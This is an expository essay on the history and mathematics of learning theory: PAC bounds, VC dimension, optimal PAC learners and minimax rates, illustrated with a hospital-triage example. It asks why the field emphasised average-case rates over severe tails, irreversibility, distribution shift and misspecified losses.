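# Why academic learning theory pursued rates, bounds and asymptotics rather than safety questions

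## What learning theory proves and what a safety question asks

Learning theory is the mathematical study of what a procedure can learn from data, how much data it needs and what can be guaranteed about the result. It has two main branches. Statistical learning theory, which goes back to Vladimir Vapnik, mostly studies how error changes as the data grow. Computational learning theory, whose standard model comes from Leslie Valiant, also studies whether a computer can do the learning in a reasonable time. Huggins (2013) drew roughly this distinction in *Learning Theory*, a defence of the field against practitioners who saw no use in it. Both branches typically produce theorems about how quickly a learned predictor's error falls as examples accumulate. Theorems about rare disasters, irreversible mistakes or wrongly specified goals are much scarcer, and it is not obvious why.

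### Data, distribution, loss and risk

A hospital might want a program to sort arriving patients into those who should see a doctor now and those who can wait. It has records of past cases, each pairing what the nurse recorded on arrival (the input, x) with what turned out to be the right decision (the label, y). Theorists assume that some fixed but unknown probability distribution D generates these pairs, and that each case is an independent draw from it. D describes which patients turn up and how often.

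A predictor h is a rule that turns an input into a guess. A loss function puts a number on each guess, in the simplest version 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The risk of h is its average loss over D:

R(h) = E[loss(h(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from D.

With the 0-or-1 loss, risk is the error rate on future patients. Nobody can compute it because D is unknown, but the hospital can compute the empirical risk, which is the average loss on the cases it has. The usual method is to pick the predictor with the lowest empirical risk.

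The choice has to come from a set fixed beforehand, the hypothesis class H. Without this limit, the learner could choose a rule that memorized the old cases and answered "wait" for everybody else, which would have an empirical risk of zero and be useless. So the theorist asks when a good record on old cases is evidence of a good record on new ones. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), by Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht, describes this goal as "more of the same", meaning success on fresh data from the same process that produced the training data.

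### A bound, worked through

Suppose the triage program has twenty yes-or-no switches, such as whether chest pain counts as urgent, and each combination of settings is one hypothesis. H then has 2^20 members, a little over a million. Suppose also that one of them is always right, and that the hospital takes any combination that agrees with all m of its past cases. How large must m be?

Schapire and Mittal (2013), in *Theoretical Machine Learning*, lecture notes from Princeton, prove the standard answer. If

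m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)),

then with probability at least 1 − δ the chosen hypothesis has an error rate of at most ε. This is a PAC guarantee, for "probably approximately correct": δ governs the "probably" and ε the "approximately".

In the proof, a hypothesis is bad if its error rate exceeds ε. A bad hypothesis gets one random case right with probability at most 1 − ε, so it gets all m right with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is no more than e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad hypotheses, so the chance that at least one of them gets all m cases right is at most |H|e^(−εm). Requiring this bound to be at most δ and solving for m gives the formula.

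Now put in ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. The logarithm of 2^20 is 13.86 and the logarithm of 20 is 3.00. Their sum, divided by 0.01, gives 1,686 cases. That is a small number for a choice among a million rules. Changing one input at a time shows where the cost lies:

| Hypotheses | Error ε | Failure probability δ | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2^20 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 1,686 |
| 2^40 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 3,073 |
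| 2^20 | 0.01 | 0.0005 | 2,147 |
| 2^20 | 0.001 | 0.05 | 16,859 |
| 2^20 | 0.000000001 | 0.05 | about 17 billion |

Squaring the number of hypotheses less than doubles the number of cases needed, and a hundredfold gain in confidence adds only 461. Demanding greater accuracy raises the number much more. Huggins concluded that theorists should worry more about the error tolerance, ε, than about an unlucky sample.

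The assumption that some hypothesis is always right is a strong one, and without it the guarantee requires more examples. *PAC Learning* (2025), a set of University of Illinois lecture notes, states that (1/(2ε²))(ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) examples are then enough to bring every hypothesis's observed error within ε of its true error. With the same numbers as before, that is 87,760 examples.

A bound, a rate and an asymptotic statement are three ways of putting such results. The inequality above is a bound: for a definite m it gives a definite ceiling on the error, here 16.86/m. A rate keeps only the shape of the dependence on m. The ceiling shrinks like 1/m when a perfect hypothesis exists and like 1/√m when none does, so that in the second case doubling the data divides the error term by √2 and not by 2. An asymptotic statement concerns the limit alone. Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in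 Machine Learning*, recalls the classical one, that the empirical risk converges to the true risk for all hypotheses at once as m goes to infinity. It comes with no figure for how many cases are enough. (For infinite classes a measure of their richness, the VC dimension, takes over the role of ln|H|.)

### Worst case over distributions, average over patients

The order of the quantifiers in the PAC guarantee matters. The guarantee is that *for every* distribution D and every correct rule in H, *with probability* at least 95 percent over the draw of the training cases, the *average* error over new patients is at most 1 percent.

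The first part is strong because the hospital doesn't need to know anything about its patients in advance. Theorists call such a result distribution-free. Its weakness, as the explanatory post *VC Theory Overview* points out, is that although D can be any distribution, the error is measured only on that same D. Lecture notes from the University of Washington describe the independence from D as "mitigated" by this.

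The last part, the error rate, is an average. "Worst case" in a PAC theorem refers to the worst distribution, not the worst result for an individual patient. Over ten million uses, an error rate of 1 percent means about 100,000 wrong decisions. The theorem doesn't limit which patients they affect or how serious they are. They may all send healthy people to a doctor sooner than necessary.

Or suppose a condition strikes one patient in 10,000 and kills within the hour if nobody acts. A rule that tells every such patient to wait, and is right about everyone else, has an error rate of 0.01 percent. It satisfies the theorem's guarantee with a hundredth of the error allowed, yet among ten million patients a thousand would die. The training data will probably not expose the problem, because there is about an 84 percent chance that 1,686 random cases include no patient with the condition. In that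 event, the lethal rule and the correct one both make no errors on the training data.

### Four ways to leave the set-up

A "safety question" here means a question about at least one of four things that this set-up leaves out: severe tails, irreversible actions, distribution shift and a wrongly specified loss. The list is similar to the definition in *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016). The paper defines machine learning safety as reducing both the risk of harmful outcomes and the uncertainty that comes from not knowing the probabilities at all, and it counts an outcome as harmful only above some threshold of severity.

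The lethal triage rule is a case of a severe tail, where a few outcomes carry most of the harm. Varshney observes that for a diagnostic model which will meet only a handful of patients, the largest error matters more than the average one. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, makes the same complaint about whole research cultures: a success rate of 99.9 percent sounds excellent until the remaining 0.1 percent contains a catastrophe. He contrasts it with commercial aviation, where designers aim for a catastrophic failure less than once in a billion flight-hours, though he offers the figure as an analogy and not as a target for AI. (The last row of the table gives a feel for what one in a billion would cost, per decision rather than per hour.)

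A theorist could fairly reply that the loss can be changed so that a fatal delay counts 1,000 times as much as a needless consultation, which would then show up in the average. The theory allows this for any loss with a fixed maximum. But the number of cases the bound requires grows with the square of that maximum, so if the hospital still wants its average loss to within 0.01 of one needless consultation, it needs about 88 billion cases instead of 87,760. Sharper bounds that account for how rarely the large losses occur would reduce that number, but they cannot supply examples of an event missing from the sample.

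Language models have the same problem of scale. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note that evaluations typically use hundreds to thousands of queries while deployed models process billions a day, so tests can miss failures even when test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. If each query had a one-in-a-million chance of producing a dangerous answer, a thousand-query test would find none 99.9 percent of the time, but ten million queries would produce about ten. To address this, they extrapolate from the riskiest queries in a small test to the riskiest in a large deployment. When they used 900 queries to forecast misuse risk at 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were accurate to within a factor of ten. The method is useful, but it relies on an assumption about the shape of the distribution's tail, which is the kind of assumption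 that distribution-free theory avoids.

The basic set-up leaves out irreversible actions. A wrong decision about one patient does not affect the next draw from D, so errors add up but never compound. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) claims that nearly all of learning theory, including the part that deals with sequences of actions, assumes openly or tacitly that a learner can recover from any error. The paper gives the example of a self-driving car, which cannot make up for a crash by driving superbly afterwards. In its "Heaven or Hell" problem, one action leads to high reward forever and another to low reward forever, and the learner cannot tell in advance which is which. More data would tell it, but it can only get that data by trying an action and risking low reward forever.

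Where single errors do little harm, a guarantee about average performance may be nearly all that is needed. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which outlines a structured argument that an AI system is safe to deploy, explicitly relies on this. The argument applies only in low-stakes contexts, defined as those where an unacceptable outcome takes many bad actions.

Distribution shift occurs when the patients a rule is used on differ from those it was trained on. A theorem that holds for every distribution does not cover this. It covers a rule trained and used on ordinary winter patients, or one trained and used during an epidemic, but not a rule trained in one setting and used in the other. Varshney and Alemzadeh add a less obvious case. Even when the training data come from the right distribution, they may leave large regions of possible inputs empty because those inputs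 are rare. In those regions, the predictor's answers depend entirely on assumptions built into H. These are realistic concerns, since *Patterns, predictions, and actions* describes current predictive models as surprisingly fragile, with small natural changes in the data enough to degrade them noticeably.

Finally, the loss itself may not measure what people want. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) describes a car that learns by imitating human drivers. Many people roll slowly through stop signs, so a perfect imitator breaks the law. Worse, a model can improve its average score by predicting more exactly how people drift left or right on a wide road, while becoming much more dangerous in front of a rare obstacle, which barely affects the average. The paper's central observation is that a PAC guarantee concerns one fixed loss and one fixed distribution, and the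 gap between these and the true objective can remain even when learning succeeds completely. Even with infinite human driving data, the car would still roll through stop signs. Varshney gives a case where it is not even clear whose objective is the true one. A loan applicant wants approval whatever the prospects of repayment, society wants fair treatment for protected groups, and the lender, whose objective the usual loss function reflects, wants approval only where repayment is likely.

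More data of the same kind will eventually reveal a severe tail, though it takes many samples. More data does not help with the other three, and this is a large part of why they fit so poorly into a theory whose main variable is the sample size, m.

Studying the average is still reasonable. Varshney separates consequential uses, such as diagnosis, lending and sentencing, from low-consequence, large-scale uses, such as choosing the top news story on a web page. In the second group, outcomes average out over billions of clicks, and he considers risk minimization sufficient there.

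### Candidate explanations

Five explanations for the field's emphasis are worth testing, and several of them could be true together.

One possible explanation is that learning theory inherited its questions from older fields. *VC Theory Overview* describes computational learning theory as the combination of complexity theory and machine learning, and complexity theory sorts problems into easy and hard by their worst case. Statistics contributed the fixed distribution and the average over it. If inheritance is the main explanation, the founding papers should already show the full focus on rates, bounds and asymptotics, for reasons that have little to do with safety either way.

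Another explanation is mathematical tractability. Averages of independent draws converge in a well-understood way, so a proof like the one above needs only a few lines. An unknown future distribution gives a proof no comparable regularity to rely on. If this explanation is right, theorists who did attempt safety questions should have run into impossibility results, or needed strong assumptions to get past them.

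Publication incentives and taste might matter as much. Navaie argues that rewards for novelty and rapid publication favour average-case improvements and undervalue extreme risks. He is writing about AI research in general, so we would need separate evidence that the same holds for theorists, who have their own idea of a good theorem.

The simplest explanation is that for most of the field's history, few learning systems were capable enough to be dangerous. If that is right, theorists' attention should have shifted toward safety questions as the systems improved, with some lag.

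The premise may also be partly false. There is a literature on classifiers that can decline to answer and hand a hard case to a person, and Varshney and Alemzadeh already treated this "reject option" as an existing technique in 2016. If enough older work of this kind turns up, we would also need to explain why so few people outside the field associate it with safety.

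## The founding papers of PAC learning and the worst case over distributions

Three papers, from 1971, 1984 and 1989, established the PAC guarantee. If learning theory inherited its emphasis from them, they should show it. All three use an average over one fixed distribution. But the concern with exact rates came later than one might expect, and the 1984 paper contains a guarantee about individual inputs that the later standard definition omits.

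### Frequencies and probabilities

By the law of large numbers, the frequency of a single event approaches its probability as the sample grows. In 1971 Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis asked when this happens uniformly over a whole class of events, meaning that the largest gap between frequency and probability in the class shrinks to zero. Uniform convergence matters for learning because "hypothesis h is wrong about this patient" is an event whose probability is the risk of h and whose frequency is the empirical risk. If the empirical risk converges to the risk uniformly over the hypothesis class H, the hypothesis with the best record on old cases will also be close to the best on new ones.

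For a finite class, one can add up each hypothesis's chance of failure. That sum is useless when H is infinite, so Vapnik and Chervonenkis instead counted the ways H can label a sample. For example, there are infinitely many rules of the form "urgent if the temperature lies between a and b", but they can label 100 given temperatures in only 5,051 of about 10^30 possible ways. Their proof uses a second sample of the same size. If a hypothesis's frequency in the first sample is far from its probability, its frequency in the second will probably be different, and the class can label the two samples together in only finitely many ways.

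The VC dimension, d, is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. For the temperature rules it is 2, because no interval can contain the outer two of three temperatures and leave out the middle one. Once m exceeds d, the number of labelings grows no faster than roughly m^d, while the chance of a misleading sample shrinks exponentially with m and eventually outweighs that growth. This is a theorem in probability, so it holds whether the events are misdiagnoses or coin tosses.

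### Learning as computation

In *A Theory of the Learnable*, Valiant (1984) sought a model of learning as precise as the models of mechanical calculation that had made computability theory possible. He defined learning as acquiring a program without explicit programming. He required it to take a polynomial number of steps, meaning that the time grows like a fixed power of the problem's size and doesn't double with each added variable. The paper's nine references include nothing by Vapnik or Chervonenkis.

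Valiant's learner has two sources of information. One supplies random positive examples of the concept, at the frequencies with which they occur in nature. The other is an oracle, perhaps a human expert, that tells the learner whether a given input is an example. For every distribution of the positive examples, the learner must, with probability at least 1 − 1/h, find a rule that misses at most a fraction 1/h of them.

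One of his algorithms needs no oracle, and triage can illustrate it. Suppose the concept is "this patient can wait", and the true rule is a list of conditions that must all hold, each joining at most two facts with an "or", such as "no chest pain or a normal heart trace". The program starts by requiring every condition of this form, so nobody may wait. For each example of a patient who could wait, it then removes the conditions that the patient did not meet. No example can remove a condition that belongs to the true rule, so the program never classifies a patient as able to wait who is not, though it may send some patients to a doctor sooner than necessary.

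That half of the guarantee holds for every input, including inputs missing from the training data, rather than only on average. It would still hold if the mix of patients changed. This procedure could not produce the lethal triage rule that a PAC theorem allows. The assumptions are strong, since the true rule must have the stated form and every example must be correct. Valiant attached no special importance to the property. He wrote that he ruled out false positives only because his classes of rules did not require them, and that two-sided errors might be preferable elsewhere. The later definition counts both kinds of error together.

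Valiant also accepted a loose bound on the number of examples. For 20 yes-or-no facts and h = 100, his bound is about 12.8 million, while the counting argument for finite classes gives about 114,000. Both bounds are polynomial in the number of facts, which was the criterion.

In the paper's closing remarks, Valiant discusses inputs outside the natural distribution. He imagines a robot that teaches other robots to recognize elephants by exclaiming "elephant" whenever one appears. Teacher and learner have to agree on nearly all natural inputs, but "their behavior on unnatural inputs is irrelevant", so nobody has to describe all possible worlds. Valiant deliberately left distribution shift out of the founding model, and sensibly, because a learner that had to be right in every conceivable situation would need far more information than examples can provide. The omission matters little for recognizing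 elephants, but more for a triage program at the start of an epidemic.

### What complexity theory contributed

Complexity theorists judge an algorithm by its hardest instances. They show that a problem is hard by reduction, that is, by proving that a fast solution to it would also solve another problem believed to be hard. Valiant used both methods. His positive results cover every rule in a class, and he used cryptography to study the limits of learning.

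Suppose a cipher is secure even against an attacker who can choose messages and see them encrypted. A learner with an oracle is in the same position as this attacker. If it could closely approximate the encryption function in polynomial time, it would have broken the cipher. So if such ciphers exist, some functions that are easy to compute are impossible to learn efficiently. Valiant's 1985 paper *Learning Disjunction of Conjunctions* added an NP-completeness result to this evidence, and also gave algorithms that tolerate some errors in the examples. In 1989, Michael Kearns and Valiant showed that predicting Boolean formulas or finite automata even slightly better than a coin toss is as hard as problems such as factoring large integers.

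These results showed a second way learning can be impossible. In the worst case, which here means the hardest rule to learn, the data contain enough information, but no feasible computation can extract it.

### The theorem of 1989

The statistical and computational lines met when Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (1989), extended Valiant's model to geometric concepts with the methods of Vapnik and Chervonenkis. Their main theorem, which assumes that some rule in H is always right, has two parts. If d is infinite, no learner can meet the PAC guarantee for all distributions with any fixed sample size. If d is finite, any learner that picks a rule from H consistent with its data succeeds with

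m ≥ max( (4/ε) log₂(2/δ), (8d/ε) log₂(13/ε) )

examples. In the other direction, no learner of any kind can succeed with fewer than ((1 − ε)/ε) ln(1/δ), or with fewer than a number that grows in proportion to d.

Suppose the hospital replaces its twenty switches with a points score, which weights each of twenty measurements and classes a patient as urgent if the total exceeds a threshold. There are infinitely many such scores, but their VC dimension is 21. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the theorem shows that about 174,000 cases are enough and that no method can manage with fewer than 297.

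The paper's own example, learning what counts as a "medium build" in men, is milder. The concept is a rectangle on a chart of weight against height, and the learner draws the smallest rectangle around the positive examples. The proof uses a strip along the inside of each edge of the true rectangle, wide enough to have probability ε/4. If the sample hits all four strips, the region the learner's rectangle misses has total probability less than ε. The chance of missing a given strip is at most (1 − ε/4)^m, so (4/ε) ln(4/δ) examples are enough. With the same ε and δ this is 1,753, while the general formula, with d = 4, gives about 33,000. A proof that uses the shape of one class can give a much smaller number than a formula that covers every class.

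The part of the lower bound that grows with d rests on a no-free-lunch argument. Suppose H can label d points in every possible way, and the points are equally likely. A learner that has seen m of them has no information about the others' labels. Whatever it guesses for an unseen point, the guess is right for exactly half of the rules that fit its data. Its error, averaged over all the rules, is therefore at least (d − m)/(2d), so its error on some rule must be at least that large. If d is 1,000 and the learner sees 500 examples, that is an error of at least 25 percent. Without a restriction on H, d has no limit, and no sample size is large enough to provide the guarantee.

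Ehrenfeucht, Haussler, Kearns and Valiant strengthened this bound to (d − 1)/(32ε), for small ε and δ. Their worst-case distribution puts nearly all its probability on one uninformative point and spreads the rest over the others. So rare inputs were part of the theory from the start, but only as a reason why learning takes many examples.

### Why theorists wanted to assume nothing about the distribution

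There was a good case for this choice of question. An analysis that assumed measurements followed a bell curve, for example, would hold only to the extent that they did. A distribution-free theorem requires the data to be drawn independently from an unchanging source, and these conditions are at least easy to state.

The worst case also makes lower bounds possible. If a theorist may choose the distribution, one hard distribution is enough to prove that no learner can do better than a given bound. When the upper and lower bounds match, the problem is solved. Blumer and colleagues already pointed to a sharp divide between classes with finite d, which a learner can learn from a reasonable sample, and classes with infinite d, which it cannot learn uniformly at all. Few questions about complicated real systems have such clean answers. This also supports the explanation from tractability, since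 the assumption that makes the proofs work also excludes a changed population.

The worst-case distribution may be nothing like the hospital's, so 174,000 may be a large overestimate. For neural networks with very large d, the formula often gives no useful limit. The worst-case assumption addresses uncertainty about the distribution, not harm to patients, although the two kinds of caution are easy to confuse.

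The examples in the 1984 and 1989 papers concern elephants, tables and men of medium build, and would have given readers little reason to raise safety questions. This fits the explanation that learning systems were too weak to be dangerous, though a mathematician might choose such examples whatever the state of the technology.

### From separate traditions to one field

These ideas took some time to become a field's shared starting point. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, a historical column in Communications of the ACM, describes the approaches that dominated AI from the 1960s to the 1980s as owing nothing to statistics or probability. Hosking, Pednault and Sudan, in *A statistical perspective on data mining*, treat classical statistics, Vapnik's theory and computational learning theory as three approaches that developed largely independently.

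*The Formation of the Statistical Learning Paradigm*, a draft history by the statistician Cosma Shalizi (2023), dates both the paradigm and the field of machine learning to around 1985 to 2000. In his account, machine learning is in one sense the heir to a wide range of attempts since the 1950s to build machines that learn, in various senses of the word, but current researchers would find many of those attempts hard to recognize. If that is right, the restriction to a fixed distribution and a measured error helped unify a scattered subject, and newcomers would have learned that restriction as the definition of the problem.

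The computational branch got its own meeting in 1988, the first Workshop on Computational Learning Theory (COLT), now called the Conference on Learning Theory. COLT later began to publish open problems. In one of the first, in 2004, Manfred Warmuth proposed a candidate for the best possible PAC learner, in response to a question that was by then fifteen years old.

### The logarithmic factor

Up to constant factors, the 1989 results implied that (1/ε)(d ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ)) examples are enough and that (1/ε)(d + ln(1/δ)) are necessary. The bounds differ by a factor of ln(1/ε) in the d term. This factor is 4.6 when the error rate ε is 0.01 and 20.7 when ε is one in a billion.

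A small example shows where the extra factor comes from. Take 1,000 equally likely inputs whose correct label is always "no", and let H contain every rule that answers "yes" on at most ten of them, so that d = 10. A consistent but unlucky learner answers "yes" on ten inputs it hasn't seen. Its error stays at 1 percent as long as ten unseen inputs remain. After m examples, about 1,000·e^(−m/1000) inputs are still unseen, which falls to ten at m = 4,605. The lower bound has the form d/ε, which is 1,000 here. In this example, a more careful choice from H would avoid the extra factor. But Larsen (2022) explains in *Bagging is an Optimal PAC Learner* that for some classes, every learner that returns a member of the class incurs it.

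The solution was to let several rules vote, since the majority vote need not belong to H. Hans Simon supplied the key argument in 2015. Suppose one voter is wrong on a region that has probability p. A second voter, trained on m independent examples, will have seen about pm correctly labeled cases from that region, so it will usually be right where the first is wrong. Simon used voting to shrink the factor to one that grows extremely slowly. Hanneke removed it altogether in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (2015, published in a journal in 2016) by training the voters on overlapping subsets of the data, chosen by a recursive scheme. For 16,384 examples, the scheme produces 2,187 voters.

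Simpler methods followed. Larsen proved that bagging, a standard technique from 1996 that trains each voter on a random resample of the data, is also optimal. His theorem needs only about 240 voters in the same case. *Optimal PAC Bounds Without Uniform Convergence* (2023) reached the optimum without the tool that Vapnik and Chervonenkis had introduced. Aden-Ali, Høgsgaard and colleagues (2024) conjectured in *Majority-of-Three* that three voters, each trained on a separate third of the data, are enough. Rawal and Zhivotovskiy (2026) proved the conjecture in *Majority-of-Three is Optimal*, using language models to help shorten the proof.

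Warmuth's candidate has the best possible expected error, averaged over training samples, but *The One-Inclusion Graph Algorithm is not Always Optimal* (2022) showed that it can do badly in the PAC model. Aden-Ali and colleagues show that, for some classes and distributions, its error is of order d/(δm) with probability at least δ. At δ = 0.01, that is a hundred times the usual d/m. Theorists therefore did notice that a good average can hide a bad tail, and they treated this as a defect. But the tail they studied came from unlucky training sets, whose probability δ limits, rather than from unlucky patients.

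The practical gain was small. Here is what the successive theorems guarantee for the hospital's points score, again with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05:

| Theorem | Learner | Cases proved sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| Blumer and colleagues | any consistent score | 174,000 |
| Hanneke | vote over recursive subsets | 4.8 million |
| Rawal and Zhivotovskiy | vote of three | 24 billion |

The guarantees get worse as the rates get better, because the constants in the proofs grow from about 83 to 1,800 and then to 10 million. With these constants and a large d, Hanneke's formula gives a better bound than the one from 1989 only at error rates below about 10^−66. The figures measure how loose the proofs are and give little indication of how the methods would perform on real patients. Hanneke called his constants quite large and named reducing them as the next step. Larsen observed that Hanneke's algorithm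 had no significant practical impact, partly because it needs so many subsets.

The work's value goes beyond the factor of 4.6. It established that the best learner sometimes has to choose a hypothesis outside the class even when the true one is inside it, and it gave a justification for a popular heuristic twenty-odd years after practitioners had adopted it. The problem was also attractive to mathematicians because everyone agreed on the definitions and the lower bound was known, so any proposed solution could be checked. There was no comparable agreement on what counts as a catastrophe. Researchers have since studied how much computation such learners need, in *Efficient Optimal PAC Learning* (2025), and the harder case where no hypothesis is perfect, in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (2026).

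## Minimax rates in statistics

Statisticians sought matching upper and lower bounds long before learning theorists did. Their usual result is a minimax rate, which is the fastest that any method can shrink its worst error over a stated set of possible truths as the sample grows. How cautious this standard is depends on what the theorem lets vary and what it holds fixed, even though "worst error" sounds like a safety term.

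### Wald's game against Nature

In a 1939 paper, Abraham Wald treated estimation and hypothesis testing as a single problem of choosing a decision based on data. Schneeweiss (2005), in *Abraham Wald*, finds all the main concepts of decision theory in that paper, though not always under their later names, and calls the theory the paradigm of modern statistics. Wald published the full version of the theory in *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950).

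The statistician starts with a set of truths, meaning the distributions that might have generated the data, and a loss for each decision under each truth. Wald called each of these "a datum" of the problem, so both come from outside the theory. The risk of a method under a given truth is its expected loss plus the cost of collecting the data. (Wald's risk averages over the samples that a method might receive, whereas the risk of a predictor concerns one finished rule.)

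Usually no method has the lowest risk under every truth. A statistician who knew how probable each truth was could average over them, but Wald thought that such probabilities often didn't exist or weren't known. In that case he considered it reasonable to minimize the maximum. Leaving out the cost of the data, the minimax risk with n observations is

R_n = inf over methods of ( sup over truths P of E_P[loss] ).

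The supremum (sup) is a method's highest expected loss over all the truths in the set, and the infimum (inf) is the lowest such value that any method can reach or approach.

Suppose a hospital doesn't know whether an infection is rare or common in its town. Program A has an expected loss of 1 if the infection is rare and 9 if it is common. For program B, the losses are 4 and 5. The minimax choice is B, because its maximum expected loss is 5 and A's is 9. Someone 90 percent sure that the infection was rare would prefer A, because its average loss would be 1.8, compared with 4.1 for B.

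Wald described the problem as a game in which Nature picks the truth and the experimenter picks the method. He conceded that one can hardly say Nature wants the experimenter to lose, but thought it "perhaps not unreasonable" to act as if it did.

Wald also wrote that when one kind of mistake could cause deaths and another could only lose money, it may be desirable to put a separate limit on the probability of the first kind, and his general theory still applies under such limits. He noted that Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson had considered, in 1933, tests with a third outcome, "no choice". The founding text could therefore accommodate a safety constraint if someone supplied one. But Wald also suggested that when a realistic loss was too complicated, a loss of 0 or 1 would often be good enough, because it only requires sorting decisions into correct and wrong. This simpler loss ignores how severe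 each error is.

### Le Cam and the limits of testing

Lucien Le Cam connected Wald's theory to large-sample approximation. In 1959 he introduced a distance between statistical experiments, which the Institute of Mathematical Statistics, in *Remembering Lucien Le Cam* (2021), considers fundamental to fitting asymptotics into Wald's framework. His 1973 paper *Convergence of Estimates Under Dimensionality Restrictions* linked rates of estimation to testing. With n observations, two possible parameter values must be a certain distance apart for a test to distinguish them well, though imperfectly. In the usual problems with finitely many parameters, the error of a good estimator shrinks at the same rate as that distance as n grows.

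Le Cam and Wald had both worked on problems with high stakes, so ignorance of such problems does not explain the form of their theories. In Yang's *A Conversation with Lucien Le Cam* (1999), Le Cam recalled that his first job, at the French electricity company, occasionally involved the question of how large a dam's spillway should be for a once-in-a-thousand-years flood. Wald had worked on inspection plans for war production.

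### Establishing a rate

An example in Lafferty, Liu and Wasserman's *Minimax Theory* (2010) shows the whole procedure. In hospital terms, let x be a measurement taken from each patient, with values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and let m(x) be the average severity of illness among patients with that value. Each patient's severity is m(x) plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The hospital knows only that m never changes faster than x does. How accurately can it estimate m(0) from n patients?

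For the upper bound, it is enough to analyze one method, since the best method's worst-case risk can't be higher. Suppose the hospital averages the severity of all patients with x between 0 and h. Patients further along the scale may differ from those at 0, which biases the average by at most h/2. About nh patients fall in this window, so the noise in the average is about 1/√(nh). A wider window allows more bias but reduces the noise. The two balance when h is about n^(−1/3), and the error is then also of that order. With 1,000 patients and h = 0.1, the bias is at most 0.05 and the noise is about 0.1, so the typical error is at most about 0.11.

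A minimax lower bound has to hold for every possible method, including ones nobody has invented. Le Cam's two-point argument establishes such a bound using two possible truths that no method can reliably distinguish using the data.

1. Under the first truth, m is 0 everywhere. Under the second it has a small spike at the edge, with height ε at x = 0, falling to 0 at x = ε.
2. Only about nε patients have measurements under the spike, and noise mostly hides it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much evidence each patient gives for one truth over the other, is ε³/6.
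3. With 1,000 patients and ε = 0.16, the total evidence is about ln 2. Any procedure for deciding between the two truths then errs at least one time in eight, if each truth is equally likely.
4. An estimate of m(0) yields such a procedure: choose the truth whose value at 0 is nearer to the estimate. Whenever that choice is wrong, the estimate is off by at least ε/2.
5. So under at least one of the two truths, the expected error is at least ε/16, or about 0.01.

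For general n, the right ε is again proportional to n^(−1/3). The upper and lower bounds therefore differ only by a constant factor of about 11, and n^(−1/3) is the minimax rate. With 8,000 patients, both bounds are half as large as with 1,000.

The spike raises something close to a safety question, because it represents a small group of patients who are sicker than their neighbours and barely detectable in the data. In the proof it serves only to explain why estimation is slow, much as rare inputs did in the lower bound for PAC learning.

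Comparing two possible truths usually gives too weak a lower bound on average error over the whole range of x, because one narrow bump adds little to the average. Statisticians instead divide the range into k slices and put either a bump or nothing in each, which gives 2^k possible truths. They keep a large subset in which any two truths differ in at least an eighth of the slices, then apply Fano's inequality, a result from information theory that limits how reliably data can identify one possibility among many.

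### Stone's rate and the price of dimension

Charles Stone defined the optimal rate precisely. In *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Estimators* (Stone, 1980), an exponent r is optimal if no method's error shrinks faster than n^(−r) uniformly over the class of possible true functions, where n is the sample size, and some method achieves that rate. The paper proves such a rate for estimating an unknown function at a point. Stone's *Optimal Global Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Regression* (1982) extended the result to error over a whole region.

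Let d be the number of measurements and β the smoothness of the function, roughly the number of its derivatives that the statistician can bound. The optimal rate for the squared error is n^(−2β/(2β+d)).

The window argument explains the exponent. A window of width h in each of d directions contains about nh^d patients, so the variance is about 1/(nh^d). If the statistician fits a suitable polynomial inside the window, as Stone did, the bias is about h^β and its square h^(2β). Setting h^(2β) equal to 1/(nh^d) gives h = n^(−1/(2β+d)), which leads to Stone's rate. With β = 2:

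| Measurements d | Squared error shrinks like | Data needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | n^(−4/5) | 2.4 times as much |
| 4 | n^(−1/2) | 4 times |
| 20 | n^(−1/6) | 64 times |
| 100 | n^(−1/26) | 67 million times |

The last figure is 2^26. In a hundred dimensions, halving the width of a window cuts its volume by a factor of 2^100, so nearly every local window contains no data. A model with a fixed, finite number of parameters usually needs only twice the data.

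The figures in the table depend on the assumed smoothness as much as on the dimension. If the function had 50 bounded derivatives instead of two, halving the squared error in a hundred dimensions would take four times the data. Nobody can determine the number of bounded derivatives from a hospital's records, yet whether the theorem is encouraging or hopeless depends on it.

Stone's 1982 paper also covers the largest error anywhere in a fixed region, which comes closer to a guarantee for every type of patient. This adds only a logarithmic factor, which multiplies the unsquared error by about three for d = 1, β = 2 and a million cases, constants aside. The result is a real worst case over inputs, but it depends on smoothness, which rules out sharp spikes, and on having data everywhere in the region. The 1980 theorem assumes that the density of inputs near the point stays above some positive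 level, and Stone thought his rate was probably unachievable where the density falls to zero, as it does for a rare condition.

### Why a matched rate suits academic work

As in PAC learning, matching bounds settle what the best achievable rate is, and researchers can check the proof without access to a hospital or dataset. Rates also let researchers compare rival methods. Lafferty and colleagues recount that Peter Bickel and Elizaveta Levina proposed an estimator for large tables of covariances in 2008. A year later, Cai, Zhang and Zhou proved that its rate was not minimax and constructed an estimator whose rate was, which made the newer method better by an undisputed criterion.

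The format is easy to teach as well. Kandasamy's *Lower Bounds*, lecture slides from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, uses one plan for classification, regression, density estimation and several kinds of sequential learning: define the problem, prove an upper bound for an algorithm, then derive a matching lower bound. Solving one problem also raises the next. *Optimal global rates of convergence* answers "Question 1" of Stone's 1982 paper by obtaining the same rate without assuming that the inputs are bounded. Le Cam's two-point method also remains in use. *Minimax Rates for Estimating Powered Sliced Wasserstein Functionals* (2026), on estimating a distance between two probability distributions, uses it for much of its lower-bound analysis.

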